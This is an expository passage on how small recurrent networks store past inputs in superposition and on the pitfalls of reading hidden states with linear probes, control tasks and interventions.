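Without a ReLU, this arrangement is more than four times worse than no memory, almost entirely because of projection interference. Trained linear networks use a different spiral. In one network with $k = 3$, the directions for all ages first lined up with the readout, so the network hardly distinguished between them. Later in training, they spread out in order of age. By training step 17,500, $W_h$ rotated the state by about 29 degrees and shrank it to 0.77 of its length at each time step, which put the directions for ages 0 to 3 within about 86 degrees of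 one another. The measured loss followed the formula closely throughout training.

The formula also shows why old inputs have to fade. Its terms rearrange into a multiple of $(g_k - 1)^2 + \sum_{s \ne k} g_s^2$ plus a second non-negative term, so an input that never stops affecting the output adds to the error at every later step. On very long sequences, the average error stays finite only if the *spectral radius* of $W_h$, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. The exceptions require an exact balance between the weights that training would almost never produce. For a two-unit spiral, the spectral radius is the shrink factor per step.

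### The interference-free space

A ReLU on the output changes which arrangement is best. Every state whose inner product with the readout is negative now produces an output of 0, so half of the space is free of projection interference. When inputs are so rare that two seldom overlap, the expected error is approximately

$$p\nu\Big[(\mathrm{ReLU}(g_k) - 1)^2 + \sum_{s \ne k} \mathrm{ReLU}(g_s)^2\Big].$$

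In the worked example, the linear readout's projection interference is $4.48\,p\nu$. The ReLU reduces it to $0.06\,p\nu$, and the remainder comes from age 7 and a few later ages. The best strategy puts ages 0 to $k-1$ into the free half and lets only age $k$ leave it.

A linear recurrence can only approximate this, because it has to turn every input by the same angle at every step. For each of 20 settings, Sharma and colleagues trained 100 two-unit networks with a linear recurrence and a ReLU readout. The table gives the angle between ages 0 and $k$ in the best network of each group, with the spectral radius in brackets.

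| Delay | Inputs always present | 30% present | 10% present | 3% present | 1% present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79° (0.67) | 274° (0.56) | 268° (0.46) | 180° (0.45) | 273° (0.35) |
| 3 | 82° (0.76) | 269° (0.56) | 270° (0.47) | 270° (0.45) | 270° (0.43) |
| 5 | 86° (0.84) | 797° (0.90) | 257° (0.76) | 230° (0.50) | 232° (0.48) |
| 7 | 94° (0.89) | 107° (0.91) | 265° (0.87) | 256° (0.80) | 248° (0.76) |

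With dense inputs, the directions that matter span about 90 degrees, much as in a fully linear network. With sparse inputs, they span about 270 degrees, so they cross the free half on their way to the readout. The worked example also spans about 270 degrees, but it shrinks more slowly than the trained networks do.

When Sharma and colleagues repeated the experiment for $k = 7$ at 200 levels of sparsity, with 1,000 networks at each level, the angle in the best 5% jumped abruptly from one range to the other. In the table, this jump comes between 30% and 10%, whereas networks with delays of 2 and 3 have already jumped at 30%. This makes sense because a longer delay allows more inputs to overlap.

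They speculate that cancellation explains the dense arrangement. States in the free half are harmless alone but subtract from the output when the target input is also present, as ages 1 and 3 did in the example. The arithmetic supports this explanation. A spectral radius of 0.45 instead of 0.7 would reduce the leak at age 7 from 0.24 to 0.04, but the output from age 1 would fall from −2.04 to −4.94. Strong shrinking is therefore worthwhile only when inputs seldom overlap, and the spectral radius does generally fall as inputs become rarer. It also rises with the delay, because otherwise the input would be tiny by the time it was needed.

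Even the best of 100 runs can produce an unusual solution, such as the network that turned through 797 degrees, more than two full circles.

### Smooth and sharp forgetting

With a linear recurrence, old inputs shrink by the same factor at every step but never disappear completely. Sharma and colleagues call this *smooth forgetting*. A ReLU in the recurrence allows *sharp forgetting*, because a state with no positive coordinates becomes zero at the next step.

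The state is defined slightly differently here, as the sum before the activation function, $h_t = W_x x_t + W_h\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1})$. An input still has a consistent direction in each later state if it is the only input present. For any value $x \ge 0$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x\,v) = x\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$, so the input's value scales every later state without changing its direction.

An example with hand-chosen weights shows how much this helps. Let $W_h$ have rows $(-3, 5)$ and $(-1, 2)$, let a new input lie along $(3, 2)$, and let the readout be $(2, -3)$ followed by a ReLU.

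| Age | State | Output before the ReLU | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0 |
| 4 and later | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

This two-unit network solves the 2-delay task exactly for isolated inputs, but composition interference alone makes it fail on two inputs in a row. When those inputs reach ages 1 and 2, the state is $(1, 1) + (2, 1) = (3, 2)$, which is also the state for a single new input. The network outputs 0 when each of the two inputs is due, then outputs 1 one step after the second was due.

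Trained networks with a ReLU in the recurrence learn similar arrangements when inputs are sparse. In the best networks, inputs of every age before $k$ lie in the free half, and only those of age $k$ lie outside it. After age $k$, $W_h$ sends the input into the quadrant where both coordinates are negative. The more usual definition of the hidden state applies the ReLU first, which sets both coordinates to zero, so an input being discarded leaves no trace in the hidden state that a person would examine.

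### Inputs kept whole or dropped

To see how the two kinds of superposition compete, Sharma and colleagues gave two-unit networks five inputs, each present 1% of the time. They weighted the inputs' errors almost equally, from 1 for the first down to 0.89 for the last. For each delay, they again trained 100 networks with ReLUs and kept the best.

| Delay | Inputs kept | Directions held (inputs × ages) |
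|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 |

At a delay of 0, the result is the familiar pentagon. As the delay grows, the network drops whole inputs and remembers the rest for the full delay. Remembering all five for a shorter time wouldn't help, because an input that fades before age $k$ contributes nothing to any correct output. At a delay of 3, the network remembers one input, which takes four directions. Remembering a second would have raised the number to eight.

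Geometry explains part of this trade-off. With several outputs, a remembered input causes no interference only if its direction has a negative or zero inner product with every readout. Five readouts arranged in a pentagon make this impossible, because every direction in the plane has a positive inner product with at least one of them. A two-unit network therefore has to give up some of these readouts to store an input for later without interference.

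An input can therefore be missing from a small network's hidden state even though it is nearly as important as the one the network kept. Chance also partly determines which input a network keeps. Networks kept the first input most often, but some kept a slightly less important one instead.

Remembering one input for longer seems to be easier for a network than remembering more inputs. In the thesis that preceded the paper, Sharma hypothesises that temporal superposition is fundamentally easier than spatial superposition under reasonable conditions. This is probably because ages 0 to $k-1$ have no readouts of their own, so they can crowd together in the free half. The two-unit networks mentioned earlier, which held one very rare input for up to 13 steps, are consistent with the hypothesis, but nobody has proved it.

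Wider networks behave the same way and keep more inputs. With 10 inputs and a delay of 2, a network has to hold 30 directions. The best two-unit network kept two inputs, and the best five-unit network kept many more with some interference. The best ten-unit network kept all ten with almost no interference. Its 30 directions overlap heavily, but nearly all the overlap is on the negative side, where the ReLU removes it.

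Sharma and colleagues also trained 1,000 networks with 100 units on 75 inputs at the same delay. In every network, inputs of the wrong age had negative inner products with the readouts on average. Inputs of the right age had positive inner products with the readouts in the best networks, but negative ones in some of the worst. These failures probably occur because a ReLU passes no gradient back from a negative output. With a leaky ReLU, which lets a little of the negative signal through, no network failed this way.

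This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because exact reproduction needs an inner product of 1 for inputs of the right age, and the average stayed below 0.1 even in the best of these networks. The signs match the theory, but the networks seem to have reproduced most inputs weakly or not at all.

### The limit on linear memory

Researchers studied memory in recurrent networks long before anyone called it superposition. In 2002, Herbert Jaeger defined a network's *memory capacity* by how well its output can reproduce earlier inputs. For each delay, the best linear readout recovers some share of the input's variance, and the memory capacity is the sum of these shares over all delays. Jaeger showed that the capacity of a linear network cannot exceed its number of hidden units.

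The proof is short if the inputs are independent. Once each past input is rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the inputs behave like perpendicular vectors of length 1. Every linear readout lies in the space that the $m$ units span, and the share recovered at each delay is the squared length of that input's projection onto this space. For perpendicular unit vectors, these squared lengths add up to at most $m$. The argument doesn't require a linear recurrence, so the limit also applies to ReLU networks with linear readouts. If a network receives several independent inputs at each step, the limit applies to their total. Linear readouts from the 100-unit network with 10 inputs can therefore recover the equivalent of at most 10 perfectly remembered steps per input on average.

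In *Memory of Recurrent Networks*, Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2024) discuss how a linear network's memory capacity equals the number of linearly independent vectors among $W_x, W_h W_x, W_h^2 W_x$ and so on. For most choices of weights, this number is the full width of the hidden state, so the network reaches the limit. Many published measurements are lower, and they call the difference the linear memory gap. Limited numerical precision can cause such a gap, because repeated multiplication by $W_h$ makes the later vectors tiny and nearly parallel, and a computer may then fail to distinguish them.

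The spiral with the 90-degree turn reaches the limit exactly if the count includes the current input. It also shows what a ReLU adds:

| Age | Share recovered by the best linear readout | Share recovered by a ReLU readout, for very rare inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| 4 and later, total | 0.12 | (not read) |
| Total | 2 | 3.76 |

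The two-unit state holds four inputs, but linear readouts recover only two inputs' worth of variance in total. The inputs of ages 0 and 2 lie in opposite directions, as do those of ages 1 and 3. A ReLU can therefore separate each pair when inputs are rare, as it does with opposite features in the feedforward models.

### Tokens stored along random directions

This kind of storage doesn't require training. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) analyses networks that store a sequence of tokens, such as letters. Each of the $D$ possible tokens has a fixed random vector of $N$ numbers. At every step, the network multiplies its state by a matrix that preserves lengths, then adds the current token's vector. To find which token arrived $K$ steps ago, the decoder undoes $K$ multiplications, takes the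 inner product of the result with each token's vector, and picks the token with the largest inner product.

Suppose that the entries of the vectors are $+1$ or $-1$ and that the network has stored $M$ tokens. The right token scores $N$, and the stored tokens add random noise with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{NM}$. The ratio of signal to noise is $s = \sqrt{N/M}$. The right answer wins if it beats all $D - 1$ competitors, which happens with probability

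$$P = \int \varphi(z)\,\big[\Phi(z + s)\big]^{D-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution.

| Units | Tokens stored | Accuracy with 27 possible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 85% |
| 100 | 20 | 59% |
| 200 | 10 | 99% |

Guessing would be right 4% of the time, so 100 units still hold a good deal of information about 20 letters, though no single letter can be recovered reliably. Frady and colleagues put the maximum at about half a bit per unit, or around 50 bits for 100 units, which is the information in ten or eleven random letters. A network that learned its encoding and decoding did no better.

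Their setting differs from that of Sharma and colleagues because a token arrives at every step, so the decoder doesn't rely on sparsity in time. It only has to identify the token, and it succeeds because each step contains just one token from a known list. This is another way inputs can be simpler than the number of dimensions suggests.

If the matrix preserves lengths, every new token adds noise to all the old ones, and on an endless stream the memory eventually fails altogether. Frady and colleagues avoid this with weights that shrink the state, or with units that saturate, so that recent tokens stay readable while older ones fade. With a shrink factor of $\lambda$ per step, the ratio for a token of age $K$ on a long stream is

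$$s(K) = \lambda^K \sqrt{N(1 - \lambda^2)},$$

which is highest when $\lambda^2 = K/(K+1)$. The best factor is 0.87 for an age of 3 and 0.94 for an age of 7. Sharma and colleagues' trained networks with dense inputs had 0.76 and 0.89. The numbers differ, as one would expect with two units and no random vectors, but in both cases the network should forget more slowly if it has to remember for longer.

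Neuroscience has a related dispute about working memory. One theory gives each remembered item its own slot, and the other treats memory as a limited resource that all items share. Sharma and colleagues find both in their networks, because each age has its own direction but the directions overlap when space runs out. (*Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models of working memory* (2024) considers separate subspaces for items of different ages as one of three hypotheses.)

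### Conditions behind the results

The theory for ReLU networks assumes that the state rarely holds more than one input. This is a strong assumption because inputs remain in the state for many steps. With a shrink factor of 0.7, an input takes 13 steps to fall to 1% of its original size. If a single input is present 1% of the time, the chance that another one arrived within the same 13-step window is 11%. With ten such inputs, the chance is 73%. A wide network can keep some of these apart in different dimensions, but its state still usually holds more than one input.

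Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the other main restrictions, which are that successive inputs are independent and the task is pure recall. In most real sequences, each input partly predicts the next, which should reduce what the network has to store. A network that only has to report whether the number of 1s was odd can discard the inputs and keep a single bit, so a long sequence need not crowd its state. Crowding depends on how much information about the past the network needs for later outputs, and sequence length matters only by changing that amount.

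The results also depend on the delay being fixed. In preliminary experiments, each sequence had a new random delay between 0 and 10, and a cue marked when the network should start its output. As an input aged, its vector in the hidden state then often mainly shrank along one line instead of following a spiral. Several inputs often shared a line, and even with seven inputs the networks used only two or three main directions. The pentagon came back in one sparse setting with a linear recurrence and a ReLU readout. Two units are too few to solve this task properly, so the results are weak evidence about wider networks, but they suggest that the rotation through the free half arises partly because each input is always needed after the same delay.

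Ordinary training often misses these arrangements. The plots show the best of many runs. When Sharma and colleagues trained 1,000 networks per setting, fewer than half met loose criteria for the expected geometry in all but one setting. The share was 11–31% for linear networks, 21–54% for those with only a ReLU readout, and 8–31% for those with ReLUs in both places. These percentages come from two-unit networks, which are unusually hard to train, but someone who trains one small network and examines its hidden state should still not expect to find the optimal spiral.

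The one partial attempt to rediscover the findings is described in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026). Du and Chung gave groups of six AI agents the research question and the k-delay task, but withheld the original paper and disabled web access. The agents ran their own experiments in a shared environment called Station. Du and Chung had divided the original paper's results into ten findings in advance, and a language model judged whether the agents' final reports stated each one with supporting evidence.

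| Group of findings | Average recovered over three runs |
|---|---|
| Linear networks: ordered directions and smooth forgetting (3) | 60.5% |
| Non-linear networks: sharp forgetting and the dense–sparse shift (3) | 7.4% |
| Trade between number of inputs and length of memory (4) | 53.7% |
| All ten | 41.9% |

This gives some independent support to the linear results and the trade-off, but almost none to sharp forgetting. The agents spent much of their effort on improving memory performance and seldom looked at how networks discard old inputs, so the lack of support isn't evidence against sharp forgetting. The scoring was also lenient in places, because any reproducible, ordered change of direction with age counted, even if it wasn't a spiral.

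The agents may not have been fully independent either. Sharma's thesis is dated June 2025, and the training data for the agents' underlying models ended between January 2025 and January 2026. Du and Chung say they cannot rule out earlier exposure to the findings, although agents needed experimental evidence for a result to score, even if they recalled it.

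## Reading a named concept with a probe

Someone examining a hidden state rarely knows which directions the network used to store its contents. A *linear probe* is a linear decoder trained on labelled examples to read one named concept. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers used probes heavily between 2016 and 2019 and catalogued a great deal of information in networks' activations. It is harder to draw conclusions from such a catalogue, because a probe can score badly on a concept that the state holds and well on one that the network never computed.

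### Training a probe

To train a probe, a researcher freezes the network, runs it on many sequences and records the hidden state $h$ at a chosen step of each. Each state is labeled with the concept's value $y$, such as 1 if a tone sounded in the last three steps and 0 if not. The researcher then fits a vector $v$ and offset $c$ so that $v \cdot h + c$ predicts $y$, usually by least squares, or by logistic regression if the concept is yes-or-no. The probe's score is $R^2$ or the share of correct answers, measured on sequences not used in the fit.

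Suppose the state is a weighted sum of feature directions plus a remainder $\xi$ that the sum doesn't capture. Shi and colleagues split the output of a probe for feature $i$, leaving out the offset, into three parts:

$$v \cdot h = \underbrace{(v \cdot w_i)\,f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \ne i} (v \cdot w_j)\,f_j}_{\text{cross-talk}} + \underbrace{v \cdot \xi}_{\text{residual}} .$$

In a recurrent network, the cross-talk also includes the same input at other ages.

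Training adjusts $v$ to keep the signal and reduce the other two terms, so $v$ does not have to point along the feature's own direction. In the earlier two-step example, the probe $(1, -1)$ reads the current input with a signal of 1 and no cross-talk, even though it points 45 degrees away from that input's direction, $(1, 0)$.

A probe and its feature direction can differ far more than this. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) start with nearly perpendicular directions. They then add one long vector to every feature direction and a different long vector to every probe. The vector added to the probes is nearly perpendicular to everything else. All the feature directions are now nearly parallel, and each is nearly perpendicular to its own probe, yet every feature can still be read when few are active. This can't happen if all the vectors have length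 close to 1, because each probe must then nearly coincide with its feature direction. A probe's weights therefore don't reliably show how the network stores a concept.

Separating close directions also amplifies noise. If two directions of length 1 meet at an angle $\theta$, the shortest probe that reads one and is unaffected by the other has length $1/\sin\theta$. This length is 1.4 at 45 degrees and 5.8 at 10 degrees, and the residual grows in proportion to it.

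### When a probe misses what is there

The one-dimensional code $h = f_1 - f_2$ gives the simplest case of a misleading low score. Both features are independent and equal to 1 with probability $p$, so each has variance $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$. The covariance of $f_1$ with $h$ is $\sigma^2$ and the variance of $h$ is $2\sigma^2$. The best linear probe therefore explains

$$R^2 = \frac{(\sigma^2)^2}{\sigma^2 \cdot 2\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

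of the variance of $f_1$, whatever the value of $p$. The ReLU readback described earlier reaches $1 - p/(1-p)$, which is 0.95 when $p$ is 5% and 0.99 when it is 1%.

The best linear probe outputs $p + h/2$. At $p = 0.05$, it outputs 0.55 when only the first feature is present and −0.45 when only the second is. When features are rarer, the probe makes fewer of these errors, but there is also less variance to explain, so its score stays the same.

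The choice of score matters as much as the choice of decoder here, because a probe with an $R^2$ of one half can still detect almost perfectly whether a feature is present. Used as a detector with a cut-off at 0.3, the same probe gives no false positives for the first feature and detects it in 95% of the cases where it is present.

No cut-off helps a linear probe read the concept "exactly one of the two features is present". The concept's value is $|h|$, which a V-shaped decoder reads without error, but its covariance with $h$ is zero, so every linear probe has an $R^2$ of 0. Subtracting the average state without the concept from the average state with it gives no direction either, because both averages are zero. Shi and colleagues note that such mean differences can miss any property that leaves the average unchanged.

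Recurrence easily produces this problem. In the two-unit spiral from the delay task, the directions for the four most recent ages form two opposite pairs. A linear probe for "an input arrived in the last four steps" would need a positive inner product with all four directions, which is impossible. If inputs are isolated and equal to 1, the concept can be read from the length of the state, which shrinks at every step and first falls below 0.3 at age 4. A length of at least 0.3 then means that an input arrived in the last four steps.

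A low score can also mean that there was too little data to find the direction. Suppose a network has 100 units with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1, and that the concept shifts the average state by a distance $\Delta$. A mean-difference probe fitted to $n$ states, half with the concept, is right on new states with probability of about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2/2}{\sqrt{\Delta^2 + 4 \times 100/n}}\right),$$

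where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\Delta = 1$, a probe that knew the direction exactly would be right 69% of the time.

| Labelled states | Accuracy on new states | Cosine between two independently fitted directions |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 56% | 0.09 |
| 400 | 64% | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 68% | 0.91 |

On 40 test states, guessing has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so an accuracy of 56% looks no different from guessing. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) develops a threshold of this kind for language models, for deciding when a probe's failure is informative. *Excess Separability* (2026) gives the usual view that a failed linear probe shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at the place examined. In a recurrent network, that place includes the time step.

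### How much width a decoder needs

The code $h = f_1 - f_2$ has only one dimension. Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be for one fixed set of linear probes to read all $d$ features. They allow any combination of up to $k$ active features with values between −1 and 1, and require every reading to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. A width of order $k^2 \log d is enough, and at least order $(k^2/\log k)\,\log(d/k)$ is necessary.

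A classical 2006 result by Candès and others shows that a decoder based on sparse optimisation needs only order $k \log(d/k)$ dimensions. Of all the sets of feature values that would reproduce the state, the decoder picks the one with the smallest total size. We can do this by hand for three non-negative features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. The directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three values leaves the state unchanged. If the true values are $(1, 1, 0)$, the candidates are $(1+c, 1+c, c)$, and the smallest non-negative one has $c = 0$. The decoder therefore recovers both active features exactly, whereas reading each along its own direction gives one half.

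The $k^2$ comes from the worst case, where cross-talk from all $k$ active features shifts a reading in the same direction. Two random directions in $m$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the error in that case is about $k/\sqrt{m}$, and keeping it below $\varepsilon$ takes $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions. A sparse optimiser accounts for the other active features when estimating each value, so their overlaps don't add up.

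Choosing better directions does not remove this limit. Garg and colleagues consider the table of every probe's response to every feature. This table has rank at most $m$, and a low-rank table with large diagonal entries must also have large off-diagonal entries, even within any sizeable subset of the features. Counting these entries shows that some probe responds strongly to at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those responses have the same sign, so an input containing only those $k$ features pushes the probe's error past the tolerance.

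Adding an offset and a ReLU to each probe doesn't change the bound for yes-or-no features. A ReLU never reverses the order of two scores, so if its output separates "present" from "absent", a cut-off on the linear score does too. The ReLU succeeded on $h = f_1 - f_2$ only on average, whereas this guarantee must also cover the rare inputs where both features are present.

A linear probe does better on most inputs because cross-talk partly cancels. Vompa (2026) proves in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that if the directions are random, then with high probability a width of order $k \log d$ is enough for any one given combination of active features. The formulas in the two proofs give the following sufficient widths for 1,000 features, a tolerance of 0.5, no noise and a 5% chance that the random directions fail.

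| Active features | Every combination at once | One given combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | 85 |
| 3 | 1,211 | 255 |
| 10 | 13,449 | 848 |

The guarantee for all combinations is useless at three active features, because it requires at least 1,000 units, enough to give every feature its own. A network of 100 units has a guarantee only for one active feature at a time. These conditions are only sufficient, so smaller widths may still work. However, remembering inputs raises $k$. If ten inputs are each present 10% of the time and the network holds each for five ages, five input–age pairs are active on average.

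The theorems hold for any vector that is a sum of feature directions, including a recurrent state of that form. But Vompa tested the formula on simulated random directions, whereas the directions $W_h^s W_x$ in a recurrent network are related to one another by $W_h$. A sparse optimiser also requires every feature's direction, which labels for one concept don't provide.

### Fitting any labels at all

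High scores mislead more often in small studies. A linear probe can fit any labels on 65 states in 64 dimensions, provided the states don't all lie on one hyperplane. The probe has 64 weights and an offset, so fitting the labels means solving 65 independent linear equations in 65 unknowns, which is always possible.

Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 extends this to larger samples. For $n$ states in general position in $m$ dimensions, where no hyperplane contains more than $m$ of them, the number of yes-or-no labellings that a linear probe can fit perfectly is

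$$2\sum_{i=0}^{m} \binom{n-1}{i} .$$

Dividing by $2^n$ gives the chance that a probe can fit random labels without error.

| States in 64 dimensions | Chance of a perfect fit to random labels |
|---|---|
| 65 | 100% |
| 100 | 99.9% |
| 130 | 50% |
| 160 | About 1% |
| 200 | Less than 1 in a million |

The states of a trained network may span far fewer dimensions than it has units, in which case the smaller number matters. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) works out function counts for structured data. Either way, a probe's accuracy on its training states is evidence only if those states greatly outnumber the dimensions.

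Testing on new states solves this only if they come from sequences the probe wasn't trained on, because consecutive hidden states are often nearly identical. Suppose we record 20 sequences of 50 steps, give each sequence one of two labels at random, and divide the 1,000 states randomly into training and test sets. If each sequence's states stay close together, a probe on 64 units can learn any labels for the 20 clusters, and nearly every test state has a neighbour in the training set. The probe then scores close to 100%, even though the labels are random. If we hold out whole sequences instead, its accuracy falls to about 50%.

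Even that may not be enough, because two sequences with the same opening produce exactly the same states until they differ. With yes-or-no inputs, there are therefore at most eight possible states after three steps. The test sequences must also have different openings from the training sequences, or the probe should read only states from after the sequences differ.

Studies of language models take similar precautions. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* puts all sentences built from the same template in the same set. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) applies a stricter check to Pythia-410M, a transformer, by fitting part-of-speech probes separately to two halves of the data that share no sentences. A measure built from each probe's directions followed nearly the same course in both halves, with a median rank correlation of 0.93. Each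 half contained about 88,000 words, so this reliability can't be assumed for a probe trained on a few hundred sequences.

### Separating the probe from the network

A probe that is accurate on new sequences may still have learned to compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the hidden state. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn on its own. They studied ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, so this is one of the few results on probing methods from recurrent networks. ELMo is much larger than the networks considered here, however.

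The real task was to name the part of speech of each word. In the *control task*, each word in the vocabulary had one random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because linguistic information doesn't help predict random tags, the probe has to memorise each word's tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
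|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so we can learn little about ELMo from its high accuracy. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training examples and weight decay made non-linear probes more selective on this task. Dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, did not consistently do so.

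Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer had slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than probes on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but those on the second were 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word easier to identify, and a probe can get most tags right from that alone.

Control accuracy therefore depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this as an objection. Its probe reached 74.5% on a control task, which made it look the least selective of those compared, while other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity is useful for comparing probes on the same states, but it doesn't measure only what a probe can memorise.

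Probing a small recurrent network requires a harder control task than giving each input symbol a random label. With only ten symbols, the probe has ten labels to memorise, and it can do so whenever the current symbol can be read from the hidden state. Giving a random label to each combination of the last three symbols raises the number to 1,000 and also tests the network's memory of earlier symbols.

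Another comparison uses an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) fits the same probes to a pretrained language model and to 100 copies with random weights. The difference in probe performance shows how much is due to training. A comparison with guessing can't show this because it mixes what the model computed with what was already in its input. In a test of how well the model's layers represent places, the difference due to training was small.

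Probes can read many things from random networks. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Hänni and others that suitable random one-layer networks allow a linear readout of the AND of every pair of inputs, with error shrinking roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$. They also describe probes on an untrained chess-playing transformer that scored 0.89 for whether castling was still allowed, a property that correlates with the move number and how the game is written down.

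An untrained recurrent network is an even tougher baseline, because a linear recurrence usually reaches its full memory capacity without any training. Recovering the previous input perfectly with a probe is therefore no evidence that the network learned to store it. Running the probe on 100 randomly initialized copies of a small network takes little compute, but the copies should have a spectral radius similar to the trained network's, or they may lose past inputs faster.

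Neither control fully excludes a probe that does the last step of the computation itself. Suppose a network keeps the last three bits on three separate units. A linear probe with weights $(1, 1, 1)$ reads the number of 1s perfectly, although the network never computes that number. A non-linear probe can compute much more. From units that hold $a$ and $b$, it needs only one ReLU unit of its own to output their exclusive-or. *Excess Separability* makes the general point that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property that is computable from the input. A linear probe reduces this problem because it can compute less, but it does not eliminate it.

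Correlated concepts cause the same problem less obviously, as the light and the tone did in the earlier example. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that accurate probes often rely heavily on spurious correlations, and concludes that accuracy does not reliably show that a probe has found its target concept. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), however, linear probes on two language models were nearly perfect on their own concepts and no better than chance on unrelated ones. This test is easy to repeat by scoring every probe on every concept, using sequences in which the concepts vary independently.

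### Changing the state

A network can hold a concept and never use it. To find out, we have to change the state and watch the output. If the recurrence has no activation function, adding a vector $\delta$ to the state changes the output $r$ steps later by

$$W_y W_h^r\, \delta .$$

The experimenter therefore has to follow the output for several steps. In a network that must return each input after five steps, changing the stored value of an input of age 1 should have no effect until four steps later. Someone who looks only at the next output would wrongly conclude that the network ignores the stored value.

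*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) separates the parts of a language model that contribute only to a probe's score from those that contribute only to the model's output. In the four settings it tabulates, removing the probe-specific parts changed the model's answer in 25% of cases in one setting and never in the other three, even where the probe's score collapsed. Removing the output-specific parts changed the answer every time in three settings and never in the fourth, with little effect on the probe. The parts of a model that let a probe read a concept can therefore be largely separate from the parts that drive its behaviour.

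A unit found with a probe can also have a real but small effect on a model's performance. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Gurnee and others that limited probes to a few units and found single units that detect French text. Switching off such a unit raised the loss on French by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

When features overlap, changing one also changes the readings of others. In the pentagon, adding one unit along a feature's direction raises that feature's reading by 1, raises its two neighbours' readings by 0.31, and lowers the other two by 0.81. If one of the lowered features was present with value 1, its reading drops to 0.19, so the edit nearly erases it. If the output then changes, an experimenter can't tell whether the added feature or the nearly erased one was responsible.

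When the five feature directions have length 1 and form a regular pentagon, an edit $\delta$ changes the five readings by amounts whose squares sum to $2.5\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. Raising one reading by 1 requires a $\delta$ of length at least 1, so the squared changes in the other four readings sum to at least 1.5. Adding the feature's own direction achieves this minimum, so no other edit that raises the reading by 1 has smaller total squared side effects.

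With enough dimensions, we can avoid side effects, but only by editing along the right vector. In the two-step example, the probe $(0, 2)$ reads the previous input and $(1, -1)$ reads the current one. Adding the previous input's direction, $(0.5, 0.5)$, raises the previous input's reading by 1 and leaves the current input's reading unchanged. Adding $(0, 0.5)$, which points along the probe for the previous input, also raises that input's reading by 1 but lowers the current input's reading by 0.5.

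Removing a concept raises the same issue. Setting the second unit to zero does not fully remove the previous input, $x_1$, even though the probe for $x_1$ depends only on that unit. The first unit still holds $0.5\,x_1 + x_2$, where $x_2$ is the current input. If the two inputs are independent with equal variance, a new linear probe recovers 20% of the variance of $x_1$ from the first unit. Subtracting $x_1 \times (0.5, 0.5)$ from the state removes the previous input completely and leaves the current one intact.

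Subtracting the average state without the concept from the average state with it gives an estimate of the feature's own direction. For a yes-or-no feature that is independent of all the others, the difference is exactly that direction. If other features tend to occur with it, the difference also includes their directions, and editing a state along it changes those features too.

In a recurrent network, an edit to the hidden state also ages as an input does, so a vector that represents an input of age 1 will represent an input of age 2 at the next step. The edit can also disturb the current output, as happened in the spiral, where the input of age 1 suppressed an output that was due.

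### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels according to the evidence that each requires.

| Level | Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Encoded | Some decoder does better than a guess that ignores the state | A probe on new sequences |
| 2. Accessible | A stated kind of decoder reads the feature to a stated accuracy | The probe's $R^2$, with the kind of decoder named |
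| 3. Identified | The estimated direction is the network's own, up to sign and scale | Comparison with known directions, or a proof that the data allow only one answer |
| 4. Substitutable | A reconstruction can replace the state without changing behaviour | Running the network on reconstructed states |
| 5. Causally used | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed path | Removing or adding the feature |
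| 6. Explains the computation | The account predicts the effects of changes to which nobody fitted it | New interventions, with predictions made in advance |

A perfect fit to 65 training states in 64 dimensions doesn't even reach level 1. Control tasks help interpret a level 2 result by showing how much of the probe's accuracy could come from memorising. An untrained network can pass levels 1 and 2, since both concern what information the state contains, regardless of how it got there.

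At level 3, fitting a probe separately to each half of the data is a necessary but insufficient check. If a light and a tone always occur together, both halves give the same direction, even though that direction doesn't belong to either concept alone.

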